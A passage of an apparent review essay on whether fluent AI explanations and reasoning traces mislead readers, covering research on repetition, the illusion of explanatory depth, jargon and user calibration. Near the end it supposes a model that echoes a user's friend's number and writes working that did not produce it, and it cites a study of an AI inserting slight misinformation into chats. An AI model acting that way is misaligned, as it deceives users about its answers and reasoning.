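If fluency comes first, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The models differ most when knowledge is good. Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. In the knowledge-first model, the share of falsehoods that people accept rises from 5.5% to 6%. In the fluency-first model, it rises from 14.5% to 24%.

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports that a revised knowledge-first model, which allows for falsehoods being harder to refute than truths are to confirm, did about as well on existing data. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to tell the models apart, favored the knowledge-first model. Repetition can evidently affect belief in claims people know enough to reject, but firm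 knowledge may protect them more than Fazio and colleagues suggested.

Brashier and colleagues looked for a way to make people use what they know. Some students rated statements for interest at first reading, while others rated them for truth. Everyone later judged old and new falsehoods from 1 to 6, and then took a quiz that showed which of the facts they knew. The averages in the third experiment, with 68 students, were:

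| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, interest first | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Known facts, truth first | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Unknown facts, interest first | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Unknown facts, truth first | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Judging truth at the start eliminated the illusory truth effect when students knew the relevant fact, but did not reduce it when they didn't. A fourth experiment showed the same pattern after two days.

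The meta-analysis seems more encouraging, since the average effect after an initial truth judgment was only 0.10, even though most studies use statements that people are unsure about. One possible reason is that people try to be consistent with their first ratings, which Brashier and colleagues had told their participants not to worry about. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* offers another explanation, that people store a "true" or "false" tag with each statement as they judge it. In both explanations, the protection comes from the initial judgment, so it is useful only if that judgment was right. The high school graduates whom Palod and colleagues recruited to judge exam solutions would often have had no good basis for their initial judgments.

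Even professional content moderators are susceptible to the effect, but prompting them to think about accuracy helps protect them, according to *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*.

### From a premise to what it implies

These experiments measure belief in the repeated statement, whereas an argument leads from its premises to a new conclusion. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) tested whether reading a false premise changes belief in other claims that depend on it. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history. In half, the premise implied another falsehood. For example, the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 implies that it was held during both world wars. In the other half, the premise contradicted something true. For example, "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion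 in 1986" conflicts with the space shuttle Columbia's breakup over Texas in 2003.

The second kind of pair makes the experiment informative. If reading the premise only made related ideas feel more familiar, it should raise belief in the statement about Columbia or leave it unchanged. To believe the statement less, a person has to work out that Columbia was carrying astronauts, that they would have died, and that 2003 came after 1986.

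People believed the implied statements more and the contradicted ones less in all three experiments, which had 378, 286 and 475 participants. In the first experiment, Mikell and Powell told a comparison group of about a quarter of the participants that the statements were all facts. Everyone else knew from the instructions that some of the statements were false, and still showed the effect. In the third experiment, participants also saw a reminder that statements could be false with every judgment at the first reading. The effects were small. In an analysis that sorted answers into "true" and "false", the implication alone would raise acceptance of a statement from 50% to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third, where the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. The main analysis, which used the full rating scale, found an effect in all three, though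 only just in the third.

Mikell and Powell conclude that just considering a claim can lead people to believe it to some degree and to draw inferences from it. They also describe earlier work by Unkelbach and Rom, who found that people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to new statements, but believed the contradictions less. In that case, the content of what people had read outweighed the ease of processing.

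Of these findings, this one is closest to what happens when someone reads a chain of reasoning, but it only partly supports the fluency argument. If readers find an AI's wrong conclusion more believable because they follow the inference from a false premise, then showing the explanation may well raise overreliance, but not because of fluency.

### Repetition in a reasoning trace

Suppose a trace for the integral discussed earlier contains the sign error and arrives at K = −1. This value appears again in the next step and in the check of the result, and the trace ends with the wrong answer. The experiments on single statements suggest that readers would find K = −1 a little more believable at the second mention, and that later mentions would add less. Mikell and Powell's results suggest that some of this belief could carry over to the answer. But this is conjecture, because the meta-analysis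 covers statements, headlines and claims, and has no category for worked arguments.

Researchers do not yet appear to have tested how the number of times a chatbot or a reasoning trace repeats a claim affects belief in it. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment, in which users formed more false memories and recalled less correct information when an AI inserted slight misinformation into conversations. The experiment did not isolate the effect of repetition.

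Repetition might work differently within an argument. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits reduced poverty in an interview with the founder of a microcredit system and repeated it up to seven times. Repetition appeared to increase belief directly, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. Readers of a trace might react the same way, or they might take the repetition as a sign that the model is being careful.

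Readers would sometimes be right to find a repeated claim more convincing. If a model derives a result again by a different method, the agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, whereas restating it adds no evidence. DeepSeek R1's trace for the integral derives the symmetry rule twice, so a reader who finds the rule more convincing the second time may be responding to the second derivation rather than to familiarity.

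The usual experimental design is also poorly suited to testing whether restatements in a trace make a wrong answer more convincing. In 361 of the 366 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, the same people judged both old and new statements, so they could feel the contrast. A test with traces would ideally give different people different versions of the trace. Only five effect sizes come from designs of that kind, and their average of 0.17 has a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect persists without the contrast.

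## The illusion of explanatory depth

The argument's second premise is that smooth explanations make people overrate their understanding. The best-known research on overrated understanding shows something slightly different, that people overrate how well they understand everyday things even when nobody has explained them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then psychologists at Yale, named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. When people try to explain how something works, they tend to reveal that they understand it less well than they believed.

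### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* and Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describe Rozenblit and Keil's procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Sample explanations of a crossbow showed what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
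3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, saying how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question about each that required an understanding of the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding once more.

Most later experiments stop after step 3 and measure the illusion by how far ratings fall once people have tried to explain. The size of the fall varies a good deal. In an earlier experiment that Wilson ran with Marsh, 51 people explained five devices. The effect size d was 0.37 for a can opener, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition, while ratings for the fifth device did not fall significantly. Ratings tend to fall less among online participants. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people each explained one device,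 and the average rating for it fell from 3.99 to 3.60, a d of 0.20.

Rozenblit and Keil found little or no fall in self-ratings when they asked about facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or the plots of films. They concluded that the illusion is more than ordinary overconfidence, since an overconfident person should overrate those kinds of knowledge too.

A fall in ratings does not prove that the first rating was too high, because people might become too modest after struggling to explain. Tests of what people know give more direct evidence. At the University of Liverpool, 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, added the pedals, the chain and the missing part of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. About 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would interfere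 with steering. The group's average rating of its own knowledge was 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 afterwards. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated themselves higher made fewer mistakes.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this by showing 329 students pictures of 41 devices. Half of the students saw each device whole, and the other half saw it opened up or taken apart. Those who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts, and ratings were higher for the whole version of 40 of the 41 devices. In a second experiment without pictures, students who had just answered true-or-false questions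 about mechanisms also rated their understanding lower than those who had answered questions about functions.

However, confusing function with mechanism is unlikely to be the main cause. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function, although the effect may have been slightly smaller.

A related objection is that people may misconstrue the first rating, a possibility Silk-Eglit and Kurtz raised in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Someone who says they understand how a stapler works may mean that they can use one. Two of Meyers and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much this matters, because they used the same six devices with different instructions. In the second, participants were told before rating anything that "understanding" meant being able to give an unbroken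 chain of causes from start to finish. Their first ratings of the device they went on to explain averaged 3.47, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment, but explaining it lowered the ratings by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.39). The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but it suggests that clearer instructions lower people's first ratings without removing the drop after explaining.

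Another proposed cause is that people fail to separate what they know from what others know or what they could look up. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. Wilson describes an experiment in which Sloman and Rabb told people about invented phenomena, which participants could not have known about beforehand. Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they believed that scientists understood it and that the explanation was readily available.

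Rozenblit and Keil also pointed out that explanations have no clear finishing point. If you are asked for the capital of Peru, you can tell at once whether a name comes to mind. But an explanation of a zipper can always go a level deeper, so it is hard to judge in advance whether you know enough. Writing the explanation down may provide a standard. Wilson asked students what percentage of a full explanation they thought they had produced. For each additional ten percentage points, their ratings fell by about 0.36 less. Ratings also fell less when research assistants counted more causal links in the explanation, so the students were apparently responding to the quality of their explanations as well as to how they felt about them.

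Zemla and Corral connect the illusion to fluency, since familiar objects are easy to process and people may take this ease as a sign of understanding. Yet people can remember little detail about familiar objects. When Nickerson and Adams showed Americans fifteen drawings of a penny, only one of them accurate, fewer than half picked the right one. This fluency comes from having seen the object many times, so it is not evidence that a well-written explanation would have the same effect.

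### Explained and unexplained items

The usual interpretation of the fall is that trying to explain a zipper reveals gaps in what one knows about zippers. If so, it should not change what people think they know about snow. Meyers and colleagues, who work at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this by having people explain one item and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The average falls, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

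| | Item explained | Other five items | Copied a text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (six devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (six devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (devices, nature, politics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People lowered their ratings of their understanding at least as much for things they had not explained as for the thing they had. They also lowered them somewhat after copying a text, so part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. In the third experiment, ratings for the explained item fell by only 0.06 points more than in the group that copied. That figure is imprecise because each person explained only one item, and Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining one thing lowers ratings of other things more. But the results don't fit well with the idea that explaining something shows people only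 the gaps in their understanding of that thing.

Participants might have lowered all their ratings because they thought the experimenters expected it, but one result from the third experiment counts against this. People who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings for everything else. A bigger problem is that fewer people finished in the explaining groups than in the copying groups (119 versus 145 in the third experiment), which suggests that some gave up when asked to explain. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to admit ignorance.

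Wilson found a similar pattern at Lehigh University. Sixty-nine students rated how well they understood twelve devices and explained six of them, and ratings fell further for the six they had not explained. This may be partly because students rated each explained device again right after explaining it, but rated the unexplained ones again only after all six explanations, by which time they had struggled more often. In a second experiment, some of the loss of confidence remained a week later, even for devices that were new to the participants.

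Meyers's 2024 doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six experiments. Contrary to Rozenblit and Keil's findings, people showed the illusion for the plots of familiar films. They did not show it for common procedures, and when Meyers mixed procedures with the other items, the illusion disappeared altogether. Meyers also had ChatGPT score the quality of people's explanations. The further someone's explanation fell short of their first rating, the more they lowered that rating, but only for the items they had explained.

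Meyers concludes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, also feel less knowledgeable about most other things. This account fits the evidence better than a purely specific illusion or a purely general loss of confidence. However, the general effect seems to cause much of the fall in how knowledgeable people feel, so the size of that fall is a poor measure of how much they have learned about a particular gap.

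The difference matters for anyone who hopes that explaining will make people better judges of what they know. A general loss of confidence can improve an overconfident person's calibration, but only the specific effect can help them tell what they understand from what they don't.

### From felt understanding to opinions

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, reported that overrating their own understanding affects what people believe. They asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and sanctions on Iran, and then to explain how two of them work. After explaining, people rated their understanding lower, at 3.45 on average instead of 3.82, and their opinions became more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average distance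 from the middle of a seven-point scale shrank from 1.41 to 1.28.

In a second experiment, some people listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy works. Their ratings of their understanding fell only slightly, and the drop came from those who could not think of any reasons. Their opinions did not become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining the mechanism mattered, and that thinking harder about the policy was not enough. However, only 112 people provided usable data, and 47 of them explained mechanisms.

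Larger replications did not support the claim about opinions. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and a third experiment once, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues from 2023, in the entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*.

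The drop in people's sense of understanding therefore replicates, but its effect on their opinions does not. This weakens the fluency argument, which depends on people's sense of understanding influencing what they accept. A reader could realize they don't really follow an AI's solution and still accept its answer.

Making readers aware of their ignorance could even increase their reliance on an AI, if they think of it as the expert. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. People who had first tried and failed to explain something moved their opinions further towards a view when it came from economists than when it came from the public. It made no difference whether they had tried to explain the issue itself or something unrelated, such as how a helicopter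 takes off.

### Understanding borrowed from an explanation

None of these experiments tests premise 2 directly, because the participants overrated themselves before they had read any explanation. A direct test would give an explanation to some people and not to others, ask everyone how well they understand the subject, and then test their understanding. If the explanation raised people's ratings more than it raised their understanding, it would have made them overconfident.

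*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, because they assume that grasping what they can observe means grasping the mechanism underneath. Similarly, a reader of the faulty solution to the integral may see that it integrates by parts twice and feel that they follow it, without being able to say whether the sign in the second integration is right.

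Some of the best-known evidence comes from nine experiments on internet search that Fisher, Goddu and Keil published in 2015. People who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, then rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched. Since the subjects were unrelated, participants could not have learned the answers from their searches. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge. Searching for one explanation raised confidence about other subjects, whereas in the Waterloo findings failing to give one lowered it. But the experiments tested the act of searching, so they provide little evidence on whether a well-written explanation has more of this effect than a clumsy one.

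Fisher and Oppenheimer's 2021 paper on outside assistance is about people becoming overconfident in their own abilities when they have had help with a task. Overestimating how well one would do unaided is different from misjudging how well one understands an explanation, so the paper only indirectly supports the claim that AI explanations give people a false sense of understanding.

Zemla and Corral describe several studies that come closer to explanations themselves. In one, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, Rhodes and colleagues gave people a flawed scientific report. Those who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the math problems with tempting wrong answers described earlier, reported understanding the mechanism better than those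 who did well, perhaps because they were less likely to notice that something was wrong. In a third study, longer explanations gave a greater sense of understanding only to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among users of explainable AI, which tries to make models' decisions understandable. They used SHAP, a method that shows how much each piece of input pushed a particular prediction up or down. Each explanation covers one prediction, so users have to work out how the model behaves in general. The researchers ran one study with 40 people and another with 107 online workers, none of them technical specialists. In both, users rated their understanding of the model lower when the researchers examined that understanding.

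This suggests that users had overrated how well they understood the model, but the fall in their ratings does not show that the explanations caused this. Users might have overrated their understanding without any explanations, and the Waterloo results show that ratings can fall merely because people give them twice. SHAP explanations are also sets of numbers, so if they do produce a false sense of understanding, smooth writing is not necessary for it.

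The evidence on chatbots so far is mostly about people's estimates of their own performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who answered 20 logic questions with ChatGPT thought they had got about 17 right, but the true average was about 13. The researchers mentioned the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible reason, but they did not test whether participants understood the reasoning.

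They also suggested that an interface could ask users to explain the AI's logic back to it before accepting an answer. Users who failed would probably lose some confidence, as people do when they try to explain how a zipper works. But Meyers's results suggest that much of that loss would spread to things they do understand, and the political replications give little reason to expect that the exercise would change which answers they accept. It would be most useful if it led users to the faulty step. For example, someone explaining the integral might find the error if they had to say why K came out negative.

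## Explanations that satisfy without informing

The sense of understanding is the feeling that an explanation has made something clear, while understanding itself is closer to an ability. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes two leading philosophical accounts that identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people feel they understand something better than they do. Psychologists have also produced the sense of understanding with explanations that contain almost no information.

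### How far to trust the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Scientists and laypeople tend to accept an explanation when it feels right, and then stop looking. Trout attributes much of this feeling to two biases that operate whether or not an explanation is true.

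The first bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes were. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% showed the bias, typically remembering higher probabilities than they had given for whatever they believed had happened. Since explanations come after the event, they can make an outcome seem more predictable than it was. The second bias is overconfidence. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

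These figures support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. Participants in the overconfidence study were badly calibrated, but they were right more often when they were more confident, so their confidence carried some information. Trout also lists false theories that satisfied their authors, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, but acknowledges that Darwin found natural selection satisfying too. Such examples can't show how often the feeling of satisfaction misleads.

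One reply is that the feeling is useful because it motivates inquiry. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared it to orgasm in 1998, suggesting that the pleasure of explanation drives people to look for causes much as sexual pleasure drives them to reproduce. This is compatible with Trout's view, because the same reward could both start a search and end it. However, someone who reads an AI's explanation gets the reward without searching, so the benefit Gopnik described may be largely missing. De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, criticized Trout's argument, but mainly to defend a pragmatic conception of understanding. A more direct reply would be that better explanations often do produce a stronger feeling, which experiments can test by varying an explanation's quality separately from its superficial features.

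### Empty reasons

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the favor was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 93% agreed when the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the experimenter said they were in a rush. Having to make copies is an empty reason because it applies to everyone at a photocopier. When the favor was larger, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the experimenter said they were in a rush.

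People therefore seem to have ignored the content of the reason only when little was at stake. The small-favor groups had only about 15 people each, and the experiment measured whether people would do a favor, not whether they believed or understood anything. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites the experiment as evidence that people prefer longer explanations, which goes far beyond the result.

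Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with an algorithm in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype food recommender that gave either no explanation, a real one, or an empty one with no information about how the system had chosen. Participants reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference, and it measured trust rather than reliance.

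### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2008, described in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). People read about psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many others know something they know themselves. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the error.

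The added neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience class. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was included.

Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects by padding some explanations with unnecessary psychological wording and shortening others that mentioned the brain. On a scale from −3 to 3, neuroscience and length independently raised the average rating by 0.23 and 0.22 points. The gap between good and circular explanations was about three times as large, with good ones averaging 0.58 and circular ones −0.13.

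This is decent evidence that people find better explanations more satisfying, at least when the bad ones are circular. In a second experiment, people chose between a good and a bad explanation, or said they were equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain and 72.0% when both did, but only 51.7% when only the bad one did. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

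Technical vocabulary did not cause the effect. In a third experiment, explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" averaged 0.29, the same as explanations that referred to the brain in plain words. Explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03.

Later results are mixed but mostly support a small effect. In a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, the effect was g = 0.25, and it was stronger for ratings of satisfaction and understanding than for jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing something was. In an online study of 430 people by Väth and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But in their classroom experiment, run between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the good explanation considerably lower when it included neuroscience (0.28, compared with 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2). That experiment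 used only explanations of the curse of knowledge, so the result may be peculiar to that item.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that people are drawn to irrelevant detail from any more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. Three preregistered experiments reported in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to replicate the effect.

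### When jargon helps an explanation

Trout (2010) drew on research into fluency to explain why explanations feel right. MindBlog's *Explanatory Neurophilia* (2008) describes his similar suggestion that irrelevant neuroscience might create a misleading sense of "intellectual fluency". Jargon is a good test of this idea because unfamiliar words should make a text harder to process.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer, a claim presented to participants as a fact. The circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. A second version added jargon to this text. A third, about as long as the original, replaced some plain words with jargon and attributed the cancer to "base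 excision repair changes in bladder cells". It did not mention that base excision repair is one way cells fix damaged DNA.

The first three experiments used circular explanations, minimal ones that gave part of a mechanism, and complete ones that gave each main step. The table shows ratings of the explanations without jargon, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much adding jargon changed those ratings.

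| | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction: minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction: complete | 4.40 | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility: circular | 4.25 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.48 |
| Comprehensibility: minimal | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Comprehensibility: complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

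(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. People found the circular explanations half a point harder to comprehend with jargon (last column) but still liked them better, which is the clearest conflict with the fluency account. Even with jargon, circular explanations were less satisfying than complete ones in plain words.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. A complete explanation has few gaps to fill, so jargon only makes it harder to read. In a further experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for more than half of the rise in satisfaction. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the same people gave both ratings, since those who liked an explanation may have reported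 fewer gaps for that reason.

To test whether the jargon had told some readers something, the researchers used invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". These still raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, which may contribute to the effect but is not enough to explain it. The writer seemed more expert for complete explanations as well as circular ones, yet jargon did not make the complete ones more satisfying.

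If people assume that jargon fills a gap in an explanation, exposing the gap should make the jargon less appealing. When people tried to write their own explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Asking a follow-up question that couldn't be answered from the circular text also reduced the advantage. This assumption fits the neuroscience results too, since a plain reference to brain scans may be enough to make people think a mechanism exists.

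The same experiment almost directly tests whether explanations make people overrate their understanding. Before writing, people predicted how good others would find their explanations. Those who had read jargon made higher predictions, but 78% of their explanations in the subsample that the researchers coded contained no jargon. The writers of these jargon-free explanations made predictions 0.79 points higher than people who had read plain text. When 421 other people rated the explanations, the difference was only 0.14 points and not significant.

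Cruz and Lombrozo had expected people to overestimate the quality of their explanations after reading jargon, but on average people underestimated it in every condition. Reading jargon made them more optimistic, but not overconfident overall. A further complication is that the comparison singles out people who failed to reproduce the jargon, a group the researchers identified only afterwards.

Liking a text with jargon can be rational. A reader may reasonably suppose that "base excision repair" refers to something experts understand, and in these experiments jargon also tended to make people want to consult an expert. But the reader would be wrong to treat the term itself as the missing explanation.

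Ease of reading still matters. Where explanations had some content, replacing plain words with jargon lowered both comprehensibility and satisfaction, as the fluency account predicts. The communication researcher Hillary Shulman says in Social Science Space's *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020) that text about new technologies persuades people more when it is easier to read. But the circular explanations show that another cue can outweigh ease. Readers may sometimes even want difficulty. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people expect an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If so, a very simple account of a complicated process could seem inadequate.

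### What users think a model knows

All of these explanations were about science or everyday requests, except those in Eiband's small study. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants were not shown the model's confidence.

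Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0.26 means that confidence was off by an average of 26 percentage points. AUC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanation | Users, wording matched to model's confidence |
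|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error: PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error: GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC: GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC: PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC: GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Users generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, these figures correspond to a d' of about 0.32 for users and roughly 1.0 to 1.1 for the models. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

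The overestimate is this large partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of a broader sample. All three models are also far behind current ones.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the model sounded ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and how much it wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind of response gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than none. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were 25 and over 100. This is strong evidence that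 length affected people's confidence, but Bayes factors don't measure the size of the effect.

The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favored no difference. In signal detection terms, this resembles a shift in readiness to accept answers without a gain in discrimination. It also somewhat supports the worry that explanations raise overreliance, although people rated probabilities and did not decide whether to accept an answer.

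Length may not be the whole reason, because the models wrote the long and short versions separately. In one published example, the long "not sure" explanation later describes the answer as the most likely one, while the short version ends in favor of a different option, so readers of the long version had better reason to be confident in the answer. Weisberg and colleagues tested length more cleanly, because the words they added contributed nothing.

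For the last column of the table, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This improved both calibration and discrimination. They chose the cutoffs using the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is, but the result held up reasonably well with other cutoffs. People's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since few knew enough to find a better answer when the model's confidence was low.

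### Ease, length and signs of expertise

The word "fluent" often covers three cues that these experiments help to separate: ease of processing, length and signs of expertise. Signs of expertise are features that readers associate with people who know the subject, such as technical terms, formulas and references to brain scans.

Ease, length and jargon can conflict as cues. Replacing plain words with jargon makes a text harder to read and more expert-sounding without making it longer, while padding adds length but probably doesn't make the text easier. The cues may also persuade in different ways. Readers can mistake the ease of reading a statement for a reaction to its truth, whereas length and technical terms may suggest to them that someone has dealt with the difficult parts. If so, length and jargon both persuade by making an explanation seem complete, though researchers have tested this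 for jargon but apparently not for length.

The distinction matters for AI explanations because their formats combine the cues differently. A raw reasoning trace is long and full of notation but often hard to follow, while a summary is usually short and easy to read. If readers accept more wrong answers after seeing the trace than after seeing the summary, ease of reading is unlikely to be the reason.

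Small changes in wording could separate the cues further. The summary of the integral discussed earlier says "After performing the necessary calculations", which is easy to read but obviously skips most of the working. It could instead say "after exploiting parity and integrating by parts twice", which is about as long, harder for most people to follow, and no more help in finding a sign error. The ease account predicts that readers will be more likely to accept a wrong answer with the first phrase, while Cruz and Lombrozo's account predicts the opposite.

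## Soundness, correctness and faithfulness are different things

Someone who finds a reasoning trace convincing may conclude that the argument is sound, that the answer is correct, or that the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached the answer. Some of these can be true when others are false.

A sound deductive argument guarantees a correct answer, as long as its conclusion answers the question asked. Other inferences from one property to another are unsafe, as some simple arithmetic shows:

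- A bad step can lead to the right answer. To simplify 16/64, someone crosses out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and gets 1/4, which is correct. But the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4.
- One hidden false premise can spoil an otherwise careful argument. A car drives 60 miles at 30 mph and returns at 60 mph. The average of 30 and 60 is 45, so the car's average speed seems to be 45 mph. This silently assumes that the car spends equal time at each speed. In fact it takes two hours to go and one to return, so it covers 120 miles in three hours, at 40 mph.
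- A sound argument may have played no part in producing the answer. A user asks for 17 × 23 and mentions that a friend got 391. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and the total is 391. Every line is true, but if the model would have agreed with any number the friend suggested, the working does not show where its answer came from.

A faithful trace can also be a bad argument. If the sign slip in the integral actually led the model to π²/4 + 2, a trace containing the slip is faithful but unsound. That trace would be very useful to a developer trying to fix the model.

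Which property matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only needs the value of 17 × 23 can check that the working is sound and ignore how the model got the answer. But a reader deciding whether to rely on the model for the next multiplication needs to know whether it calculated this answer or copied it.

### Why smooth writing is a weak sign

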